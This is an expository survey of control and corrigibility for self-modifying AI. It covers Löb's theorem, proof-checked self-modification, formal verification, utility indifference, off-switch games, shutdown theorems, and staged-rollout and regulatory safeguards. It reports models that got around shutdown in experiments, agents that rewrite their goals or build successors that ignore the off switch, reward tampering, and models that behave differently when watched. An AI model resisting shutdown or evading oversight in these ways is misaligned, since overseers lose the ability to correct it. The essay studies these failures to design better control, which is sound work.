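Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If A is the false statement 0 = 1, then □A → A means that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

Let A be the statement that a given action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent can't predict which action its successor will choose, so it needs T to prove □A → A (if T proves A, then A is true) for every available action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares observe that this makes the fallback the worst of all possible policies. It would also make the gate useless, since every action would have a valid proof. If T is instead a theory that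 mathematicians trust, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent can't approve its successor this way, even if the successor is a copy of itself.

The agent can still check the successor's proofs one at a time. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same axioms. The assistant reports that it has proved the statement on which the machine is waiting to act. The machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons, but it can't act until it has checked the whole proof line by line. The same problem arises with the machine's own reasoning, since it may have a short proof that a long proof exists and be unable to use the result without writing out the long one. Checking every line removes much of the advantage of a faster successor, and a successor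 that will act when its predecessor is no longer running can't wait for approval.

None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's theorem, but it suggests that the theorem may apply less often than he hoped. He says it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they justify are good, and Löb's theorem implies that the software cannot prove a general claim of that kind.

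### Why the agent shouldn't simply trust itself

Gödel's theorem shows that T would become inconsistent if the missing principle were added as an axiom, so that the enlarged theory included the claim that whatever it proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares also show the problem with an example that needs almost no mathematics, which they call the procrastination paradox.

An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can either press the button or do nothing and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to do nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

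An agent that reasons in ZFC can't complete this argument, so it presses the button. The obstacle therefore prevents a mistake, and any way around it must prevent that mistake too. Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically help. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and others that did this ran into almost the same paradox.

### Ways round, and what they cost

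The simplest workaround, which goes back to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, uses a descending series of theories. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't approve any more this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfying. But the starting point is arbitrary, and a system that started at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and changed ten times a day could go on for more than 270 years. The greater drawback is that an agent can approve only successors that reason in a weaker theory than its own.

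A better result holds for a limited class of statements. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite series of theories, all of which prove only true statements, where each theory can prove that the next is trustworthy for statements in this class. A system could therefore keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The statements must have the form "for every time t, X is true up to t", where a computer could check each case. Their example is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Such statements express safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite time. "The AI will eventually cure the disease" is not a safety property, because the cure could always come later. The result also assumes that the system's environment is computable. It is important for control because many of the guarantees people most want about a self-modifying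 system are that it will never do something.

Weaver changes what the agent must prove before it acts. He adds a notion of being "assertible", which means roughly that a perfect rational justification exists. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, but it avoids contradiction because it can't infer in general that whatever is assertible is true. The designers therefore have to let the agent act on assertible statements. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible. The drawback is a restricted logic, in which one can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

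*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about their own reasoning, and it offers two logics that avoid the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem follows directly from the Löb Conditions, so a logic that escapes the theorem has to weaken some principle that the standard logics include.

A LessWrong post, *escaping the loebian obstacle*, argues that the obstacle disappears once an agent can hold beliefs outside its logic. An agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe they are sound, so it should believe the same of anyone else's proofs in the same logic, roughly as people do. But the successor will also act on a belief outside the logic. To approve the successor, the agent has to trust both the logic and that belief, so the original question arises again for the two combined.

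Arguments weaker than proofs might avoid this problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies estimators that weigh heuristic arguments, and finds it plausible that such an estimator could trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply. But further arguments can overturn the estimator's conclusions, so they lack the certainty that made proof attractive. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and studied such proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

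### Keeping the checker outside

The obstacle arises when a system has to prove that its own standard of proof is reliable. People can avoid it by keeping the proof checker outside the system and not letting the system change it. They then have to trust the checker on informal grounds, as mathematicians trust ZFC.

Current proposals mostly take this route. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that people should build powerful AI that provably meets written requirements, and that no other path guarantees control. Even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. Proofs are often hard to find but easy to check, so an untrusted AI can find them and a small, simple program can check them. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs code only if it comes with a valid proof. If a guarantee has to be a proof, their claim that this is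 the only path is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that people can get such a proof for the systems they care about.

The following year, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues divided the task into three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may show only that the chance of harm is below some limit. For the payments program, the world model would cover the computer and the lists that can arrive, the specification would require every payment to appear in the output, and the certificate would be a proof about the new routine. The Gödel machine's axioms already contain a world model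 and a goal. The main difference is that people can inspect all three parts and keep them out of the system's reach.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules for predicting what will happen, and even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. For example, a proof that a DNA synthesizer will never make a dangerous virus would need a model of what any DNA sequence might do inside a human body, and no such model exists.

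Engineers have a partial reply. A model doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as it allows for everything that can happen. A bridge designer, for example, assumes a load heavier than any likely traffic. People can also choose a narrower requirement. A proof that the synthesizer makes only sequences on an approved list needs a model of the synthesizer but not of the human body. Such a proof covers less, and people still have to use their judgement to draw up the list.

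Dickson's objection is strongest for claims about the physical world and weaker for many of the claims that matter in self-modification. "The new version can't write to its own test file" is mainly a claim about code, and the world model needed to prove it is a description of the processor and operating system, which people designed. Fallenstein and Soares make a similar point, that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment but a natural one for reasoning about the source code of future versions. A proof about code still rests on assumptions about the machine that runs it, and people have found bugs in formally verified software.

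### Whether AI can write the proofs

Until recently, the time needed to write proofs was a good reason to dismiss this view. Proving a program correct took experts far longer than writing it, and a system that changes ten times a day can't wait months for each proof. Language models have made proofs faster to write, at least for small programs.

Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs that provably meet them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver fills in much of the proof. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a similar tool for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean, which usually requires writing out more of the proof. On a separate test of pure Dafny verification, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.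 These figures are for 2025 models on mostly short tasks, so they don't show how well newer models would do or whether the method works on a program as large as a whole agent.

That benchmark gave models the specifications. *Verina* (Ye et al., 2025) also asked models to write them, for 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote specifications that allowed correct outputs and ruled out wrong ones for only about half the tasks. With one attempt per task, it completed fewer than 5% of the proofs.

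Errors in specifications are more worrying than errors in proofs. The checker rejects a faulty proof and nobody is harmed, but a wrong specification can go undetected, like the payments specification that overlooked duplicates. Better AI provers don't fix this, and they may make it worse by producing many correct proofs of the wrong thing. People can reduce the risk by keeping specifications short enough to read and testing them on examples before any proving starts.

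### Learned networks

Proof works best on code that people can read, but a modern AI system's abilities are mostly in its learned parameters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, such as that they would give certain advice whenever another aircraft was in a certain position. Each network had 300 simple computing units. The paper also showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that in the worst case the work required by every known method grows extremely fast as the network gets larger. Large language models are far bigger than these networks. It is also unclear what to prove about them, since nobody has a formula for "does not deceive its user".

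Tegmark and Omohundro propose to let a network learn a skill, use automated tools to extract what it has learned, and turn that into ordinary code. The proof would then be about the code, which is easier to verify than a large network. Researchers have done this for small algorithms, but not for anything close to a language model's whole range of abilities.

A more modest option is to leave the network unverified and check what it produces. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) applies this idea to programs that modify themselves. She traces it to LCF, a theorem prover from the 1970s in which an untrusted part of the program supplied evidence and a small trusted part checked it. In her version, a human, a language model or a search procedure may propose any change, but the change must come with a proof that the Lean checker accepts.

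Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose own rules can be changed while it runs. One proposed change would make it treat a number at the head of a list as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The proposal comes with a proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning roughly that it adds new behaviour without disturbing the old, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate checks the proof and accepts the change. It rejects another change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The system can even change the gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up. The paper is short and its demonstration small, so it gives little evidence of how the method would work for a large coding agent, but it does show a self-modifying program in which every accepted change has a checked proof.

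A gate that allows only conservative extensions can block repairs. If the payments program had adopted its faulty routine before anyone installed such a gate, the gate would reject the repair, because changing the output for 3, 1, 3 would not be a conservative extension. Amin's framework allows other policies, but someone has to realize that the old behaviour was wrong before choosing one that lets the repair through.

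## The view that a system can be built to go on accepting correction

People can override a gate that rejects a needed repair only if the program lets them. Some researchers therefore want to design a system's goals so that it has no reason to remove its own limits or obstruct people who want to change it. They call a system corrigible if it doesn't resist when people correct it, change it or shut it down.

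In this literature, a system's goal is whatever its choices tend to maximize. Words like "prefers" describe that pattern and don't imply feelings.

### Why goals tend to stay as they are

The standard reason to expect a system to resist correction comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their builders explicitly counteract them. One is to protect their current goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it.

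Suppose the payments program were capable enough for this to apply, and its goal were to finish each list quickly and include every amount at least once. An engineer notices the missing payments and wants to change the goal so that the program includes repeated amounts too. The change would slow the program down without helping it meet its current goal, so the program has a reason to block the repair. The same reasoning would lead a program with a good goal to block a vandal's changes, so whether goal preservation is desirable depends on whether the original goal was right.

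Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument covers goals one at a time. A system may also have the goal of respecting what people want, and then resisting them could set back its goals more than it advances them.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would keep its goal. At any step, their agent can replace its policy, which selects its actions, or its utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

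Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A constant score of 1 is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that honest play is worth 5, and that the agent would stop trying to win after the command, which is worth 0 by the original goal. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent, which would value the command as follows.

| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of the command | Value of playing on |
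|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming its policy won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for changes to its policy | 0 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to doing so because it overlooks how the command will affect its later moves, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its later self would lose at chess if it rewrote its goal, and it judges that outcome as bad by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only changes that keep its behaviour optimal by its original goal. This doesn't require a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes such as running faster.

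The proof assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do. It also covers only changes to the agent's goal, so the agent might still tamper with the chess program that reports the results. If the designers got the goal wrong and try to change it, Everitt and colleagues expect the realistic agent to resist.

### Making the agent indifferent to the button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to remove an agent's reason to resist correction. They wanted an agent that at least tolerates correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself. As a small test case, they studied a shutdown button and set five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build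 only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its ordinary job.

An obvious design gives the agent its ordinary goal until someone presses the shutdown button, and then a reward for shutting down. The size of that reward is hard to choose. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent, there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button, and disabling the button subtracts 1 from the agent's total. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent disables it. If shutting down is worth 15, the agent will try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving. Only a reward of about 10 avoids both problems, and the right figure changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

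Utility indifference, a technique due to the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. If U_N is the ordinary goal and U_S is the goal of shutting down properly, then after a press the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The correction makes the expected value the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent still shuts down on command, because nothing it does after the press can change f(a). It also won't give up any ordinary value to make a press more or less likely. But it chooses its earlier actions as if certain that nobody will ever press the button, and this has two bad consequences.

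The more serious problem concerns successors. Suppose the agent can write a new version that obeys the button, with U_N = 10 and U_S = 5, or a slightly more efficient one that ignores it, with U_N = 10.1 and U_S = −1,000. The correction after a press is 5 for the first version and 1,010.1 for the second, which brings their values to 10 and 10.1. The agent picks the second version because the correction fully compensates it for losing the ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in efficiency and however bad the loss of control. Such an agent would obey the button itself but would drop that obedience in its next rewrite if this saved any effort.

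The other consequence is a kind of self-deception. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin came up heads, so the agent calculates that this plan is worth 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about actions might fix this, but they considered the successor problem harder because the compensation is central to the technique.

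They report that the version in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) avoids the successor failure but leads the agent to take bad gambles, as if it held false beliefs. Holtman goes further in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and constructs a safety layer that the agent has an incentive to protect. He proves that it works in a large class of simulated worlds, which he calls non-hostile, and warns that hostile worlds may contain forces strong enough to break it.

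### Deferring because the human may know better

An indifferent agent has no reason to keep its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give an agent such a reason. Their robot aims to do what is good for a particular human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it.

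Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always knows which case it is, she allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by letting her decide. This depends on the robot treating a veto as evidence that the action is bad. If it treated being switched off as a random event, waiting would only reduce its chance of getting the 2.

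Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision at rate *e* in both cases. She allows the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

At *e* = 0.4 this equals 2, and the robot no longer has a reason to wait. With these payoffs, a robot that thinks an action is probably good defers only if the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

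A robot can be right to ignore a human who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot may also ignore people because it is overconfident. Suppose a good action gains 10 points, a bad one loses 10, and the human misjudges 5% of actions. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will act without letting the human stop it. If the true probability is 60%, it will average 2 points, whereas deferring to the human would average 5.5. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then does little useful work, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* extends the model to any pattern of belief and human error.

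If the robot could edit the part that makes it defer, it would have a reason to leave that part alone as long as waiting is worth more than acting. This improves on utility indifference, but the reason weakens as the system becomes more confident, as one would expect a system that keeps improving to do. The game also lasts only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

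Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The agent may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty about what satisfies people doesn't extend to the mistaken formula that determines what it tries to learn.

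### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarizes them as showing that agents that meet seemingly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent the button from being pressed, or cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Patience and a tendency to discriminate among options both make this worse, although they also make an agent useful.

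The first theorem is about an agent that can prevent a button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. The agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will press the button if it prefers the outcome it expects after a press. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

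Thorstad thinks this assumption fails in the cases that matter most. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to, because the request changes what the dog prefers. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when someone asks. The request is also evidence that something has gone wrong. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad answers that training would need to target this aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to ignore urgent requests. Neither argument shows how likely a trained system is to respect requests in this way, or to keep doing so through later changes.

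Thornley's own remedy is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It would rather do its job well than badly in the next hour, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this behaviour in gridworlds, simple games where an agent moves between squares, collects coins, and can press a button to make the game last longer. They rewarded agents for collecting coins efficiently in games of each length and for choosing each length equally often. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both.

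Thorstad objects that neutral agents collect less. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin, and pressing a button gives a longer game that offers 100. An ordinary agent presses the button every time and gets 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because it collects as many coins as possible at each game length. The training removes the agent's steady preference for postponing the end of the game, but the agent still postpones it half the time.

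The gridworld agents could not rewrite themselves, so the experiments don't test whether this pattern would survive self-modification, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. Everitt's realistic agent keeps its goal because any harmful change scores worse by that goal, but an agent with no preference between many pairs of outcomes has less reason to reject an edit that would give it a preference.

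### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) splits the agent's goal into five components. In descending order of weight, they reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. For example, the task might be worth between −10 and +10, while the first component gives +100,000 for waiting and −100,000 for acting without approval. Acting without approval then scores 200,000 points lower on the first component, and the task can make up at most 20 of them. Nayebi proves that, with large enough gaps between the weights, the best policy in a one-round off-switch game is always to wait. Unlike the robot in the original game, this agent waits even if the human is unreliable.

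An agent that obeys an unreliable human can cause harm, and Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. He guarantees a net benefit on the assumption that the human shuts the agent down whenever its action looks worse than stopping.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many rounds, create new agents, and have learned the five components imperfectly. The conditions here are very restrictive. Let γ be the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one, and let α₁ to α₄ be the weights of the four safety components, in descending order. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed a threshold that is greater than

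2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄) × γ/(1 − γ)

All four weights are at least α₄, so this is at least 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, so it can reach this amount only if γ is below 1/9. The agent must then care less than a ninth as much about each round as about the one before. The upper bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. For any γ this low, ten rounds multiply the effect of learning errors by more than 400 million. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about a patient system that works through hundreds of steps, the kind that Thornley's results make most worrying.

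The proof also doesn't show that an agent would choose to keep the five components. Nayebi would hard-wire them and make every new agent inherit them unchanged. He proves that if an attacker can overwrite them, no general procedure can decide whether the resulting agent will ever break the rules, though people can check a limited number of steps. In the example above, an accidental edit that multiplied the task's weight by 20,000 would make the task outweigh obedience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* calls for an infinitely large gap between the weights, which would withstand that edit but not one that deletes the obedience component.

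Soares and colleagues would probably object to the whole approach. They argued that penalizing manipulation leads an agent to look for methods that the definition of manipulation misses, and compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi accepts part of this objection, since his proofs shift the risk to errors in the learned components that measure obedience, honesty and impact. He says the current measures of honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or units of text, but not yet for agents that use tools for hours. There is also no finished measure of impact for open-ended actions such as writing code, which is how many self-modifying systems change themselves.

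### Whether training produces the property

Most of these proposals are for agents that maximize a goal their designers have written down. Companies instead train language models by rewarding the behaviour they want, and Nayebi notes that the usual methods merge every norm into one learned score. He proves that no single score can meet all the requirements for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind, which includes chances to tamper with the reward and disasters that get mildly positive scores. This rules out a general guarantee for agents that fully maximize such a score, but it doesn't show that any particular trained model will resist correction.

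Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) asked what an agent might learn if many goals fit its training equally well. They assumed it was equally likely to learn any of them. In a new situation with a shutdown option, each goal that favours shutting down then has equally likely counterparts that favour continuing, as long as the agent is patient enough. The more ways there are to continue, the less likely the agent is to prefer shutdown. Thorstad replies that training doesn't leave new situations this open, because models learn general concepts and apply them to cases they have never seen. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* makes a similar objection to an earlier result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that facts about most possible goals are weak evidence of how a given agent will behave.

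Experiments on trained models give mixed evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the prompt said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance.

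Thorstad reads these results as mostly reassuring, since clear requests usually worked and nothing harmful was at stake. They are less reassuring for a self-modifying system, because the models' compliance depended heavily on the wording of an instruction, and instructions are part of the scaffold that such a system may edit. An agent that shortens its own prompt to save time could remove the sentence that makes it stop, even if it had no goal of staying on.

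Training the behaviour into the parameters would protect it from edits to the prompt, but not from further training. Gong and colleagues note that fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower set of examples, can make a model more capable but less reliable at refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether protections that hold at one point survive a long series of different updates. A developer could test this by repeating the shutdown experiment after every accepted change, with requests the system hasn't seen before. But a pass would be hard to interpret, because some models behave differently when they appear to be under observation.

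## The view that partial control, as in other engineering, is enough

A developer who can't tell whether a system will accept correction can still limit the harm it could do if it doesn't. Engineers treat most machinery this way. Aircraft makers assume engines will sometimes fail, so they build airliners that can fly on one engine. Banks run software they know has bugs, and reconcile the accounts every night. On this view, nobody has ever fully controlled a complex technology, and people should judge a self-modifying system as they judge a lift, by how often it will fail and how bad the failure could be.

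Suppose the faulty sorting routine in the payments program would lose 100 payments a day if it served every customer, and each loss has a 5% chance of prompting a complaint. On average, the owners hear of the problem after 20 losses, or about five hours. If they then need a week to find the cause and restore the old routine, they lose another 700 payments. If they instead try every new routine on 1% of customers first, they lose one payment a day. The first complaint then takes about 20 days to arrive, but they lose only 7 more payments during the week of repairs, so the total falls from 720 to 27 without anyone having to prove anything about the routine. The trial does have to last long enough for someone to complain, though. A system that extended each change to all customers after a day would probably spread the fault before anyone noticed it.

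### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for treating AI like this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Such technologies change the world slowly because organisations have to rebuild themselves around them. Factory owners took about 40 years to learn how to lay out factories for electric power. If AI follows the same course, people will have decades to find and correct their mistakes.

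Recursive self-improvement is the obvious threat to this timetable. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that it would not be an exception to the pattern. He was more guarded in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

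Narayanan still wasn't very worried about self-improvement, partly because the term covers very different things. A company might claim it after a language model proposed some adjustments to its successor, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked, which engineers have done with simpler tools for years. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be a much bigger step. Narayanan expects early self-improvement to help mostly with things a computer can check, such as speed, and much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to test. He also thinks many limits lie outside the laboratory. A better model doesn't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow thousands of patients for years, and no model will predict the weather precisely a year ahead. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly expects friction in the development process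 to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

These are good reasons to doubt that a self-improving system would quickly transform the economy, but weaker reasons to think people could keep it from doing damage, because an agent can delete a company's database without being creative or waiting for a clinical trial. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, noting that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They wrote it in answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who largely accepts their economics but thinks AI's dangerous abilities, which can surprise even its developers, justify restricting what companies may release.

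Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms spread across the early internet, people responded by paying outsiders to report bugs, improving operating systems and distributing repairs faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any unaided person have been free for years, and they have come to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Restricting AI models might gain only a few months before others matched them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition caused harm. Fifteen-year-olds took down some of the biggest sites on the web, and today many schools and hospitals are poorly defended. They also concede that the US government has a poor record of making the investments resilience needs.

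In cybersecurity, defenders have been able to catch up with new attacks when they had time between them, but a self-modifying system could shorten that time. Narayanan's own measurements also limit how far the view applies today. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading AI agents rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes whether they succeed at the same task every time, improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work without supervision, or be used where the stakes are high. That would exclude a general-purpose agent that rewrites important software with nobody checking, since it would need all three.

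### Rules for products that change after approval

Regulators have had to decide how much a product may change before someone must approve it again. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess them against a list of requirements before selling them. Makers will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that they didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Makers of such systems must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs are used in later learning.

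The original assessment can therefore cover a range of future versions. A maker can describe that range if the system only adjusts itself to new data and must stay above a stated accuracy. It is hard to see how she could usefully describe it for a system that can rewrite any of its own code.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical devices. Since 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

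Suppose a company sells software that checks adults' head scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. The company's plan might sort changes to the software like this.

| Proposed change | Covered by the plan? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new scans from the scanner models already in use | Yes | Pass the locked test |
| Add a scanner model that the plan names | Yes | Pass the locked test and a separate test on that scanner |
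| Use the software on children | No | Apply for fresh approval |
| Clear scans without a radiologist | No | Apply for fresh approval |
| Lower the pass mark | No | Apply for fresh approval |

The locked test uses 2,000 scans that the training team never sees, 500 of which show bleeding. To pass, a new version must raise no more false alarms than the current one, and the whole 95% confidence interval for its detection rate must lie above 90%. A version that finds 465 of the 500 bleeds has a detection rate of 93%, with an interval from about 90.8% to 95.2%, so it passes on detection. One that finds 455 has a rate of 91% but an interval that starts at about 88.5%, so it fails.

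A plan like this works for a few updates a year, but fast self-modification would strain it. A version whose true detection rate is exactly 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing that part of the test by luck. If a system submitted 100 such versions with independent results, the chance of at least one passing would be about 92%. The company could limit the number of attempts or collect new scans for each one, but either would slow the system down. The test can also miss a kind of error, as the 200 lists without a repeated number did. The plan protects patients mainly because the software can't change the test and a radiologist still reads every scan.

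Engineers are stricter about equipment whose only job is to prevent disasters. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, covers functions such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one per 100 million. The 2010 edition rates software design techniques for each level, and two of them are close to self-modification. In AI fault correction, an AI program diagnoses and corrects faults during operation. In dynamic reconfiguration, a system reassigns its tasks to the parts that still work. The standard makes no recommendation for or against either technique at level 1, and rates both "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. A designer can still use them at those levels, but has to justify the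 choice to an assessor.

Engineers who accept imperfect machinery are reluctant to let its final safety system change itself. The Simplex design lets an adaptive program run the plant if a simple, fixed system can override it. This form of partial control still depends on people controlling the override system very well.

### Arguments instead of checklists

A fixed list of tests suits a research agent less well than a device with one job, because nobody can list all the ways the agent might fail. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

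A typical safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For an agent that edits its own scaffold, the main claim might be that it won't cause serious harm outside the company during a six-week trial. The developers could support this by arguing that the agent can't edit its gate, that it can't reach the internet, and that someone would notice within an hour if it did. Their evidence might include the permission settings, the results of hired attackers who tried to get out, and timed drills. A reviewer then looks for anything the developers missed, such as a shared server with internet access.

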